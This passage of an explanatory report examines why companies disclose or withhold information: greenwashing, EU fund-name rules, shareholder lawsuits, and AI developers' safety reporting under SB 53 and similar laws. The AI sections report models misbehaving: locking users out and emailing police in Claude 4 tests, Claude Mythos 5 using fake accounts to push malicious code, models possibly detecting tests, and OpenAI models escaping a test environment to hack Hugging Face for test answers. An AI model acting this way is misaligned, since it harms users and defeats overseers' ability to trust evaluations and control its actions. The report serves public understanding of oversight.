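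By 2025 American companies were also disclosing less detail and discussing fewer actions. The researchers say they can't yet tell whether companies are disguising their sustainability work or cutting it back. Either way, the companies appear to be avoiding politicians who object to the work itself. Full disclosure would not protect them from those politicians, whereas a company in Lyon and Maxwell's model can always escape the activist by admitting its failures.

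### When regulators police green claims

The EU's rules on fund names are a good recent example of regulation that made green claims harder to make. In May 2024 the EU's securities regulator published guidelines for funds with ESG or sustainability terms in their names, and existing funds had until May 2025 to comply. These funds must use at least 80% of their investments to meet their environmental or social aims. Funds with an environmental or sustainability term in their names must also exclude companies that earn more than set shares of their revenue from fossil fuels. The guidelines gave outsiders a way to check the word "sustainable", which previously had no exact meaning in a fund's name and was close to cheap talk.

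Funds that added ESG terms to their names attracted 9% more inflows, according to the regulator, ESMA (2026), but many funds dropped these terms in response to the guidelines. ESMA (2025) collected shareholder notices from the 25 largest fund managers in the EU, covering 924 funds that had responded to the guidelines. Of these, 600 changed their names, and 61% of the 600 dropped every ESG term. More than half of the 924 updated their investment policies, mostly by adding exclusions. Morningstar, a firm that tracks funds, estimates that at least 1,450 funds changed their names between January 2024 and mid-2025, about 31% of those the guidelines cover.

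Funds with more invested in fossil fuel companies were more likely to change their names. ESMA compared the holdings of 4,017 funds with lists of these companies, allowing for each fund's size, age, returns and type. Funds that held any of them were about 60% more likely to change their names than funds that held none, and each additional percentage point of the portfolio in these companies raised the probability by about two points. Renaming alone cut the amount held in them by funds with environmental or sustainability terms in their names from €17.4 billion to €5.9 billion.

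| Response of the 924 funds | Number of funds |
|---|---|
| Changed name | 600 |
| Updated investment policy | 530 |
| Added exclusions to the policy | 475 |
| Changed minimum investment thresholds | 179 |

These funds stopped making a claim they could no longer support, as the theory of penalties for false claims predicts. Most of this probably isn't strategic silence, the withholding of good news, though many people would call it greenhushing. Investors may be better informed as a result, even though fewer funds describe themselves as green, because the label is now a better guide to a fund's holdings. But almost half of the funds that dropped every ESG term replaced it with a word such as "Screened", "Select" or "Committed", which the guidelines don't define, and some investors may think these words mean the same as the old ones. *Greenwashing in ESG Funds* (2026), by the campaign group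 Urgewald and two other organizations, credits the guidelines with reducing fossil investments in green-labeled funds but criticizes many providers for keeping theirs by renaming the funds. Urgewald also supplied the company lists that ESMA used.

American politics explains some of the renaming. Among funds with excluded holdings, those whose managers were headquartered in the United States were about 65% more likely to change their names than comparable funds run from Europe. ESMA says that the two groups behaved similarly when a fund had no such holdings, although the American-run funds still had somewhat higher odds of renaming in its regression. Backlash therefore seems to have mattered most where a fund would have had to sell holdings to keep its name. Many index funds, however, had to change their names because the index they track had changed its name.

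Funds that kept their ESG terms cut their fossil fuel holdings by more than 40% after the guidelines came out, while those that dropped the terms barely cut theirs. ESMA warns that the fall began before the final guidelines and was partly due to investors taking money out of the funds that kept the terms. So demand for these funds may have been weakening regardless of the rules.

Evidence on other green claims is thinner. In a thesis, Kondratjeva and Vitins (2024) scored companies for greenwashing and measured how much they communicated about the environment before and after the EU proposed its Green Claims Directive, which would have required companies to substantiate environmental claims made to consumers. Companies with higher scores told investors less afterwards, but the thesis found no significant link in channels aimed at consumers. If fear of the new rules were the reason, one would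 expect the drop in consumer channels instead. In Canada, where a 2024 law requires companies to be able to prove their environmental claims, National Magazine's *From greenwashing to greenhushing* reports that some companies stopped making such claims entirely. We would expect a penalty for unproven claims to have this effect, but reports of individual companies don't show how common it is or whether the withdrawn claims were true.

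### Shareholder lawsuits

Financial reporting has a longer record of how companies respond when an outsider accuses them of misleading people. A shareholder class action, like Lyon and Maxwell's audit, can reveal what managers knew when they spoke.

Rogers and Van Buskirk (2008), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, examined companies sued in 827 class actions over disclosure between 1996 and 2005. After a lawsuit, companies were less likely to hold a conference call about their earnings or to forecast them. Those that still made forecasts looked less far ahead and gave wider ranges or no numbers, though their forecasts were as accurate as before. The sued companies' results also surprised investors more than they had before the lawsuits. Rogers and Van Buskirk conclude that litigation leads companies to provide less of the information they could later be held accountable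 for.

Lowry, in *Discussion of 'shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior'* (2009), accepts that sued companies disclosed less but questions Rogers and Van Buskirk's interpretation. Sued companies are not typical. Their share price has often just collapsed, and they may have disclosed too much beforehand, so they might have disclosed less afterward even without the lawsuit.

Changes in the law are more informative because companies don't choose them. In 1999 a federal appeals court covering California and eight other western states made it harder to bring securities class actions there. The number of suits there then fell 50% more than elsewhere. The American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019) describes a study by Houston, Lin, Liu and Wei that compared 467 companies in those states with 467 similar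 companies in other states. Before the ruling, the two groups forecast their earnings about equally often. Three years after it, the western companies averaged 2.5 forecasts a year and the others 3.5. The gap narrowed after the Supreme Court set a more uniform standard in 2007.

| Legal change | Who was affected | Threat of lawsuits | Earnings forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 appeals court ruling | Companies in nine western states | fell | fewer |
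| 2001 change in Nevada corporate law | Nevada companies | fell | fewer |
| 2007 Supreme Court ruling | Companies in the nine western states | rose | more |
| 2010 Supreme Court ruling on shares bought abroad | Companies with shares traded on foreign exchanges | fell | fewer |
| State "universal demand" laws | Companies in states that adopted them | fell | more |

The last row comes from *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure*, in which Bourveau, Lou and Wang studied state laws that made it harder for shareholders to bring derivative lawsuits, which are suits against managers or directors on the company's behalf. When the threat of litigation fell, companies issued more forecasts and wrote longer discussions of their results, the reverse of what Houston and colleagues found for class actions.

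The explanation may be what managers think a court will punish. Robinson and colleagues note that managers who fear being sued over a statement that turns out to be wrong will say less, while those who fear being sued for withholding bad news will say more. Research on financial forecasts has found both effects. The companies in Houston's study behaved as though silence was the greater risk. However, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Disclosure* (2015) reports evidence that companies that disclose more can face higher litigation costs.

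The lawsuits therefore don't settle whether Lyon and Maxwell are right, because their model has no penalty for silence. In the model, a company that says nothing is safe from the activist, whereas investors can sue a company for failing to warn them. The threat of class actions seems to have increased disclosure because it made silence risky too.

### The prediction nobody has tested

Lyon and Maxwell predict that the same increase in scrutiny will silence well-regarded companies with mixed records and make poorly regarded ones disclose everything. No published study appears to have tested this difference. There is evidence that scrutiny reduces half-truths, that dirty industries disclose more under pressure and that some companies hide good news, but the prediction is more specific than any of these findings.

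Marquis and colleagues found that scrutiny reduced selective disclosure most among companies with poor environmental performance. This fits the half of the prediction about poorly regarded companies, but a polluter can have an excellent reputation. Their data recorded whether a company appeared on any of 116 lists of admired companies, but they used this only to adjust their other estimates and didn't test whether admired companies responded differently to scrutiny.

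A proper test would need a measure of each company's reputation before the pressure began, an independent record of its successes and failures, and a sudden rise in the chance of exposure. It would also need to distinguish silence from full disclosure. The utility data come closest to meeting these requirements, because the fuel records also cover companies that never joined the registry. A researcher would still have to measure what the public thought of each utility before environmental groups took an interest in it.

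## What AI developers disclose about safety when the choice is theirs

AI developers report on safety in two main kinds of document. A system card comes out with a new model and describes how the developer tested it, what the tests found and which safeguards the developer added. A safety framework is a standing document setting out which dangers the developer tests for, such as help with making biological weapons or breaking into computer networks, and how it will respond if a model proves dangerous. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. California now requires large developers to publish some of this information, but developers started publishing both kinds of document voluntarily.

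In 2025, only four of 13 leading developers published risk results when they released their main model. If the unraveling argument held here, every developer except the one with the worst safety results would publish its results.

### The Transparency Index

That count comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of a yearly comparison of companies that make foundation models. These are the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. The index gives a company one point for each of 100 pieces of information it discloses, from the size of its training data to the names of outsiders who tested the model before release.

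Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to fill in a report. Seven did, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by about 10 points.

The final scores averaged about 41, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. All the companies except Midjourney had published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had published risk results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help sell a model, whereas risk results can expose its developer to lawsuits. On average, companies earned 40% of the points for capabilities and 32% of those for risks.

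Anthropic and OpenAI reversed this pattern. Each earned three of the five points for risks but only one of the four for capabilities, because neither published the code and other details outsiders would need to repeat its capability tests. Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned no points for risks.

Five of the companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on the safety of the most advanced models. All five finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking.

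| Forum member | 2023 score | 2024 score | 2025 score | Points for risks in 2025 (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | 3 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | 1 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | 3 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | 1 |

The gap between the highest and lowest of these five scores shrank from 42 points in 2023 to 15 in 2025. Wan and colleagues suspect that the major companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little to gain from a high one. In the unraveling argument, however, firms disclose because they gain from being recognized as better than the rest.

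### Did developers become more secretive?

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025, but the method changed each time. In 2023 the researchers relied on what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 points, which accounts for much of the rise from 2023.

For 2025 the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 questions, altered 36 and kept only nine. Many of the new questions are harder. For example, a company used to earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in general terms, but now it has to list the ones it specifically trained for. Participation fell from 14 companies to seven, and the reports that the researchers compiled themselves scored about half as high as the companies' own reports. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports a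 decline but acknowledges that the criteria changed.

The 17-point drop in the average score is therefore weak evidence that developers became more secretive. Comparing the nine companies that the index scored in both 2024 and 2025 helps a little. Seven of their scores fell, but IBM's rose from 64 to 95, and the score of Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72.

The best evidence is information that a company has stopped disclosing. OpenAI no longer names the company that supplies its computing power, and AI21 Labs no longer reports the energy it used in training. In its technical report for Llama 2, Meta described the behavior it allowed and prohibited, but it published no technical report for Llama 4. Some losses reflect a change in the product, however. Mistral lost a point because its new flagship model, unlike the old one, is not available for public download.

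None of this shows that safety reporting itself declined, because only 10 of the 100 points concern the model's risks and built-in safeguards. OpenAI's total fell by 14 points, but the company still earned 7 of the 10 risk and safeguard points in 2025.

The latest edition listed on the official page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* is from 2025. It covers models such as Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, which their developers have since replaced. Wan and colleagues expect scores on training data to improve in later editions, because EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of that data.

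### Proof, secrets and unseen tests

AI developers can rarely prove a safety result as easily as an English restaurant can prove its hygiene rating, which anyone can check against a public database. Outsiders need a test's code and prompts to repeat it, and only IBM published these for its risk tests. Five of the 13 developers named the outside parties they had hired to assess risks.

Even testers with access to a model may disagree about what a good result means. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about why the company's newer models behaved better in tests than Claude Mythos 5 had. The improvement could come from better training, or the newer models could have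 detected that they were being tested. If the second explanation is possible, publishing a good result cannot fully prove that a model is safe.

Publishing can also harm the public or the developer. A detailed account of how a model helped testers plan an attack might help real attackers, and developers have commercial secrets to protect. Google told the index's researchers that details of its training data could help people corrupt that data, and figures on computing power could help rivals and criminals work out how it builds its models. In Anthropic's entries for 27 of the 100 points, the information is listed as proprietary. Copyright lawsuits give developers another reason not to describe their training data.

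These costs probably explain much of the silence about data and computing power, on which the Forum members scored worse than the other companies, but they explain silence about safety less well. Naming an outside tester would hardly help an attacker, yet Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba did not name any. Eight companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their models from theft, even though secrecy on that subject would be easy to defend. IBM's near-perfect score doesn't prove that disclosure is easy for every company. IBM estimates that its flagship model cost about $10 million to build, and a small model probably has fewer dangerous abilities to describe.

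A developer that reports no risk results may have skipped the tests or run them and withheld the results. Outsiders usually can't tell which, so, as in Dye's model, they can't treat silence as proof of bad news.

Safety frameworks reduce doubt about whether a developer has results to disclose. A developer that has promised to test every major model for help with biological weapons will find it hard to claim later that it doesn't know the answer. In Dye's model, the promise raises θ, the probability that the developer is informed. Seven of the 13 developers had published thresholds for unacceptable risk, and nine had listed the risks they considered. But a framework raises θ only for the dangers it names, and only if the developer keeps its promise.

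### The UK test that did not take place

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to approved partners. American organizations had tested the model but the UK's safety testing institute had not, and outsiders had to interpret the missing test. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

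Anthropic did not publicly explain why it did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute. The closest it came was a sentence in the model's announcement, quoted in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). In it, Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review the most advanced models.

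On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. An administration official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure first. Stan (2026) notes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Anthropic appeared to have complied, but the company declined to comment.

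Someone reasoning like Milgrom's buyer would suspect Anthropic of hiding a bad result. The White House request is a possible innocent explanation, and in June the US had temporarily barred foreign users from two earlier Anthropic models. But the news reports don't establish whether the request came before Anthropic's decision. The UK institute also tested OpenAI's Astra model in early September, so the request may not yet have been in force, or OpenAI may have treated it differently. The cases also differ because Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to selected partners.

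On October 12 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access to new models. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Narayan had worked with the US government to secure this access, which suggests the main obstacle was in Washington. A company's refusal is still poor evidence about its model when a government may have requested it.

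### One result, two audiences

A restaurant knows that its customers want a clean kitchen, but a developer whose model can break into well-defended computer networks has news that some people will welcome and others will fear. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 to professionals who defend networks and want a model that is good at finding weaknesses. OpenAI released Astra while classifying its cybersecurity capability as "critical". But an earlier Mythos model led finance ministers and central bankers to hold crisis meetings, according to Jones. The US restrictions in June followed concerns at the Commerce Department that users could get around the models' safeguards.

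Bond and Zeng argue that firms unsure of their audience's preferences may prefer silence, which suggests that developers would keep quiet about dangerous abilities. OpenAI's rating of Astra doesn't fit this. One possible reason is that disclosing a dangerous ability also shows customers that the model is powerful, and OpenAI may care more about customers than about nervous officials. Evidence of weak safeguards has no such appeal to honest customers. Of the 13 developers, 12 published capability tests, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well their safeguards worked.

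Governments also make cruder decisions than customers do. A customer can buy a little more or a little less, but the June restrictions cut off all foreign users at once. In most countries a developer can release a model unless the government intervenes. A developer whose results aren't alarming gains nothing from officials by publishing them, because officials would have allowed the release anyway, just as the yes-or-no buyer accepts every silent seller.

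### Bad results that developers publish anyway

Some developers nevertheless publish long reports that include embarrassing results. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, published in May 2025 when no law required one, was about 120 pages long. It described tests in which the model had control of a computer, instructions to take initiative and evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. The model sometimes locked the users out of their systems or emailed journalists and the police. Anthropic presented this as a concern, but some readers thought it had intended the behavior, and the model received a lot of hostile press coverage.

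Claude Mythos 5 did worse in 2026. XenoSpectrum reports that in the UK institute's evaluation, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic's own findings on this point were as unflattering as the institute's, since both found it to be the most aggressive model they had tested.

Disclosing bad news is consistent with the theory if disclosure brings some benefit besides a better price, as Bertomeu and colleagues inferred it did for some managers. For an AI developer, the benefit might be a reputation for honesty among regulators, business customers and the researchers it wants to hire. Bad news can also show that a developer has done a lot of testing, much as disclosing early losses shows that a fund has a long record in Shaofei Jiang's hedge fund model.

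A long report can still be incomplete. Unlike the receivers in Farina and colleagues' experiment, a reader of a 120-page system card doesn't know how many results the developer had to choose from. If the card includes unflattering results, the developer at least didn't pick only its best ones. Testing by an outside body is stronger evidence, because the developer doesn't choose the tests.

### What silence costs a developer

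Unraveling depends on buyers paying less when a seller discloses nothing. Few users of AI products seem to do this, and companies outside the AI industry also face little pressure to disclose.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for any acknowledgment of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none, as did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000. Among the general-purpose AI developers in the sample, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that people did not intend. The sample leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because the researchers selected companies by stock-market value.

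Saeri and colleagues argue that companies that disclose AI risks "gain little credit for it, and may even invite criticism", because disclosure is not yet normal. This is their interpretation of why so few companies disclose, since they did not measure how customers, investors or journalists reacted. The press coverage of Claude 4 is consistent with their argument. Saeri and colleagues also point out that when so few companies report, outsiders can't distinguish those that manage their risks without disclosing it from those that don't manage them.

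Companies are more willing to mention AI risks in general terms than to describe them in detail. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify the annual reports of British listed companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. But only 4.3% of the 2025 reports met their standard for substantive disclosure, which required explaining how the harm might arise and describing concrete measures against it. Investors can't use a general warning to tell careful companies from careless ones, because any company could print it.

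Companies disclose more to audiences that can penalize them. American companies' securities filings must cover risks that matter to investors, and the companies are legally liable for misleading statements in them. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these filings with 1,901 incidents in which AI had caused harm. The companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but for only 2% of incidents that harmed society, such as by damaging news media or democratic processes. A system failure tends to cost the company money, whereas harm to society falls mostly on other people.

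Business customers seem to have a similar effect in the Transparency Index. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. A business that builds a model into its own product takes on some of the risk, so it has reason to ask how the developer tested the model. But Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored only 39, and four companies are a small sample.

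Even careful customers have little reason to pay for protection against the catastrophes that safety frameworks address. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the developer's customers would be in no more danger than anyone else. A customer who switched to a safer developer would bear the whole cost of switching and get a tiny share of the benefit.

The earlier example of costly proof shows how much this matters. Suppose again that quality, here meaning safety, is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that proof costs c. Customers now pay only a fraction w of what safety is worth. A developer at the threshold t gets wt − c by disclosing and wt/2 by staying silent, so

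t = 2c/w.

If proving safety costs 0.02 and customers pay the full value of safety, only the least safe 4% of developers stay silent. If customers pay a tenth of that value, 40% stay silent, and if they pay a twenty-fifth, no developer discloses. Disclosure falls because developers earn less from the proof, which costs the same in each case.

The weak reward for disclosure probably explains more of the silence than the failure of any other premise of the unraveling result. Secrecy and legal risk explain why developers say little about their training data, and outsiders' doubt about which tests were run makes it easier to leave out results. But if customers paid well for safety, developers would have reason to hire outside testers, publish a list of the tests they had run and accept some legal risk. When disclosure earns little, a developer's own preferences matter more. Stanford HAI similarly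 concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it, which would help explain why transparency scores in the same industry range from 14 to 95.

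## How watchdogs and transparency laws may change what AI developers say

Customers give AI developers little reason to publish safety results, so the threat of punishment may encourage disclosure more than the prospect of a better price. Watchdog groups now check whether developers' reports match the developers' promises, and three American states and the European Union require some safety reporting. Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwash can be used to predict how developers will respond. They developed it for environmental reports and nobody has tested it on AI companies, so these predictions are inferences.

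### What the audit model predicts

Suppose a developer tests a new model's safeguards against two kinds of misuse, making biological weapons and breaking into computer networks. The safeguards work against the first and fail against the second, so the developer has a mixed record, like the paper company that succeeds in its forests and fails at its river. The developer can publish both results, only the good one, or neither.

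Here r is the chance outsiders give in advance to each set of safeguards working, θ is the chance they give to the developer knowing each result, and η is again the penalty ratio. Lyon and Maxwell's formulas give these results for developers with mixed records:

| Developer | Weak penalty (η = 0.1) | Strong penalty (η = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Distrusted, patchy testing (r = 0.3, θ = 0.5) | All publish only the good result | All publish both |
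| Distrusted, thorough testing (r = 0.3, θ = 0.9) | 68% publish both, 32% only the good one | All publish both |
| Trusted, patchy testing (r = 0.8, θ = 0.5) | All publish only the good result | All publish neither |
| Trusted, thorough testing (r = 0.8, θ = 0.9) | All publish only the good result | 81% publish both, 19% only the good one |

The model implies that once disclosing only the good results becomes risky, a trusted developer with patchy testing will say nothing about mixed results, because outsiders will assume it hasn't run the tests. A distrusted developer that outsiders believe is well informed should disclose mixed results in full, because outsiders would take its silence to mean that both safeguards had failed.

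Required testing should make audits work better, because it raises θ. With a weak penalty, thorough testing moves about two-thirds of distrusted developers from half-truths to full disclosure. With a strong penalty, it moves most trusted developers from silence to full disclosure. This happens only if outsiders know about the testing, and a developer that would have to publish the results has little reason to volunteer for it.

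The prediction about distrusted developers also assumes that outsiders care about the results. In the second column of the table, a distrusted developer with patchy testing is worth 1 if it publishes both results and 0.35 if it publishes neither, a difference of 0.65. If customers pay only a tenth of what safety is worth, the difference shrinks to 0.065, and a disclosure cost of 0.1 would keep this developer silent too. When safety reporting earns developers almost nothing, a penalty aimed at half-truths may lead them to stop reporting altogether.

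In Lyon and Maxwell's model, companies can always say nothing. If the law requires developers to publish, one that would have preferred silence can make vaguer promises instead. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) quote three developers' frameworks on outside testing in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside testing "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". A watchdog would struggle to show that a company had broken such a promise.

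### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those whose revenue, with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an online collection of AI laws, requires these large developers to:

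- write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it at least once a year;
- publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days;
- publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results when they release a new frontier model, and state how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

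A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

The state's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident, makes a prohibited statement or doesn't follow its own framework. The penalty depends on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation.

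The act prohibits "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The act doesn't define "misleading", but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that published a passed test and concealed a failed one would probably have trouble using this exemption, while one that never ran the second test might find it easier. Not knowing a result can therefore still help a developer, as in Lyon and Maxwell's model. But if the developer's framework promised the test, skipping it is a separate violation.

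Developers may black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can therefore see that something was removed and wonder what it was, and the attorney general can seek the originals.

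The fine itself is small. If a success is worth $10 million more than a failure, and a developer that hides the failure has a one-in-ten chance of paying $1 million, the penalty ratio is 0.01. Even if punishment were certain, the ratio would be only 0.1, the weak penalty in the table. Any stronger penalty would have to come from bad publicity, lost customers and private lawsuits.

One commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the law's ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The good-faith exemption weakens this argument, and developers must publish their risk summaries anyway. The argument applies better to interviews, blog posts and research papers, which remain optional. Companies that shareholders had sued also cut back on optional disclosures that could get them into trouble.

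#### An incident below the threshold

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed its part five days later. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the law arguably did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm, such as death or injury. The fourth applies only if a model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to produce such behavior, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

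Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state judged the incident below the reporting threshold. OpenAI therefore disclosed it voluntarily, although Hugging Face's announcement had already made exposure more likely. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* that the company asked the state to strengthen the law in August. A developer that has already admitted such an incident has an interest in making its rivals report theirs.

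### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists the duties that both laws share with California's: safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections. New York also has an oversight office.

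The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York have no clear way of checking that a developer follows its framework. A California Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 records that legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes how New York removed its own audit requirement after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry.

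Illinois kept the requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor each year to look for material departures from the law's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and to give the report to the state (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). In the model's terms, the audit raises the chance of detection. But the auditor largely checks whether the developer followed its own framework, so a vague framework makes the audit easier to pass.

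Developers that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must have qualified independent evaluators test their models. According to Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), they must also reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

None of these rules prescribes the tests in much detail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that SB 53 and the EU rules leave the methods of risk assessment largely undefined, and that experts don't agree on which methods are best. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. If that argument is right, the state cannot write good tests and has to rely on promises that developers can make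 easier to keep.

### The Midas Project's accusations against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking the California law. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for extra safeguards against misbehavior at that level, and the Midas Project said the company had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

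The second accusation, in September, rested on a more specific promise. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, in which it said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and give each risk a tier from one to three. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

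OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explains how its practices match particular regulations. Its reports contained substantive findings, including a rating of "critical", the highest level, for Astra's cyber abilities. But the Midas Project says the older framework contains no assessment of loss of control, the danger the Hugging Face incident had just illustrated.

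No outcome appears to be public as of early December 2026. If a court found three violations, one for each release, the fines could not exceed $3 million.

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the activist must find out what a company knew, but the Midas Project only had to compare OpenAI's framework with its system cards. The February case became a dispute over what a sentence meant. In September, the framework named the categories and tiers, so anyone could see that the reports lacked them. Other developers may conclude that precise promises are riskier than vague ones. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, points out that the law lets companies choose their own rules and requires only that they follow them.

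#### How accurate a watchdog must be

A watchdog that often accuses the wrong company gives developers little reason to be careful. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, model developers who choose whether to make safe products and users who can pay for reports from a careful outlet or follow a free one that guesses at random. Suppose every user follows the careful outlet, which judges developers correctly with probability q. If being adopted is worth b to a developer and safety costs c, a safe developer expects qb − c and an unsafe one (1 − q)b. Safety pays when

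(2q − 1)b > c.

If b is 10 and c is 4, the outlet must be right more than 70% of the time. In simulations, safe development collapses when reports are too unreliable or when safety or the reports cost too much. The outlet's success also undermines it, because if every developer is safe, a user who adopts without checking gets the same products and avoids the cost of the reports.

### Changes that developers did not announce

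Safety frameworks are easier to audit if outsiders know when a promise has changed. Zhu collected every public version of the frameworks from the 12 developers that had published one, and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies, covering 710 commitments. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result.

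Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn of each change. Developers published accounts for eight of the 12 revisions, all but the four by xAI. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, and the accounts failed to fully announce 64% of them. About half of the changes not fully announced fell under a general heading, as when a company said it had revised some requirements without explaining which or how. The accounts did not mention 30% of the 392 changes, even in general terms.

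Across all 12 revisions, excluding newly added commitments, 75% of material changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies did not fully announce 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. The gap was in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions with an account.

Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerated research, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The revised version dropped the figure and the dates, while DeepMind's announcement described its definitions of dangerous abilities as "sharpened". OpenAI's earlier framework committed it to keep enabling outside research and government access. The next version replaced this with a clause that left outside testing to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the 12 items in its changelog mentioned the change.

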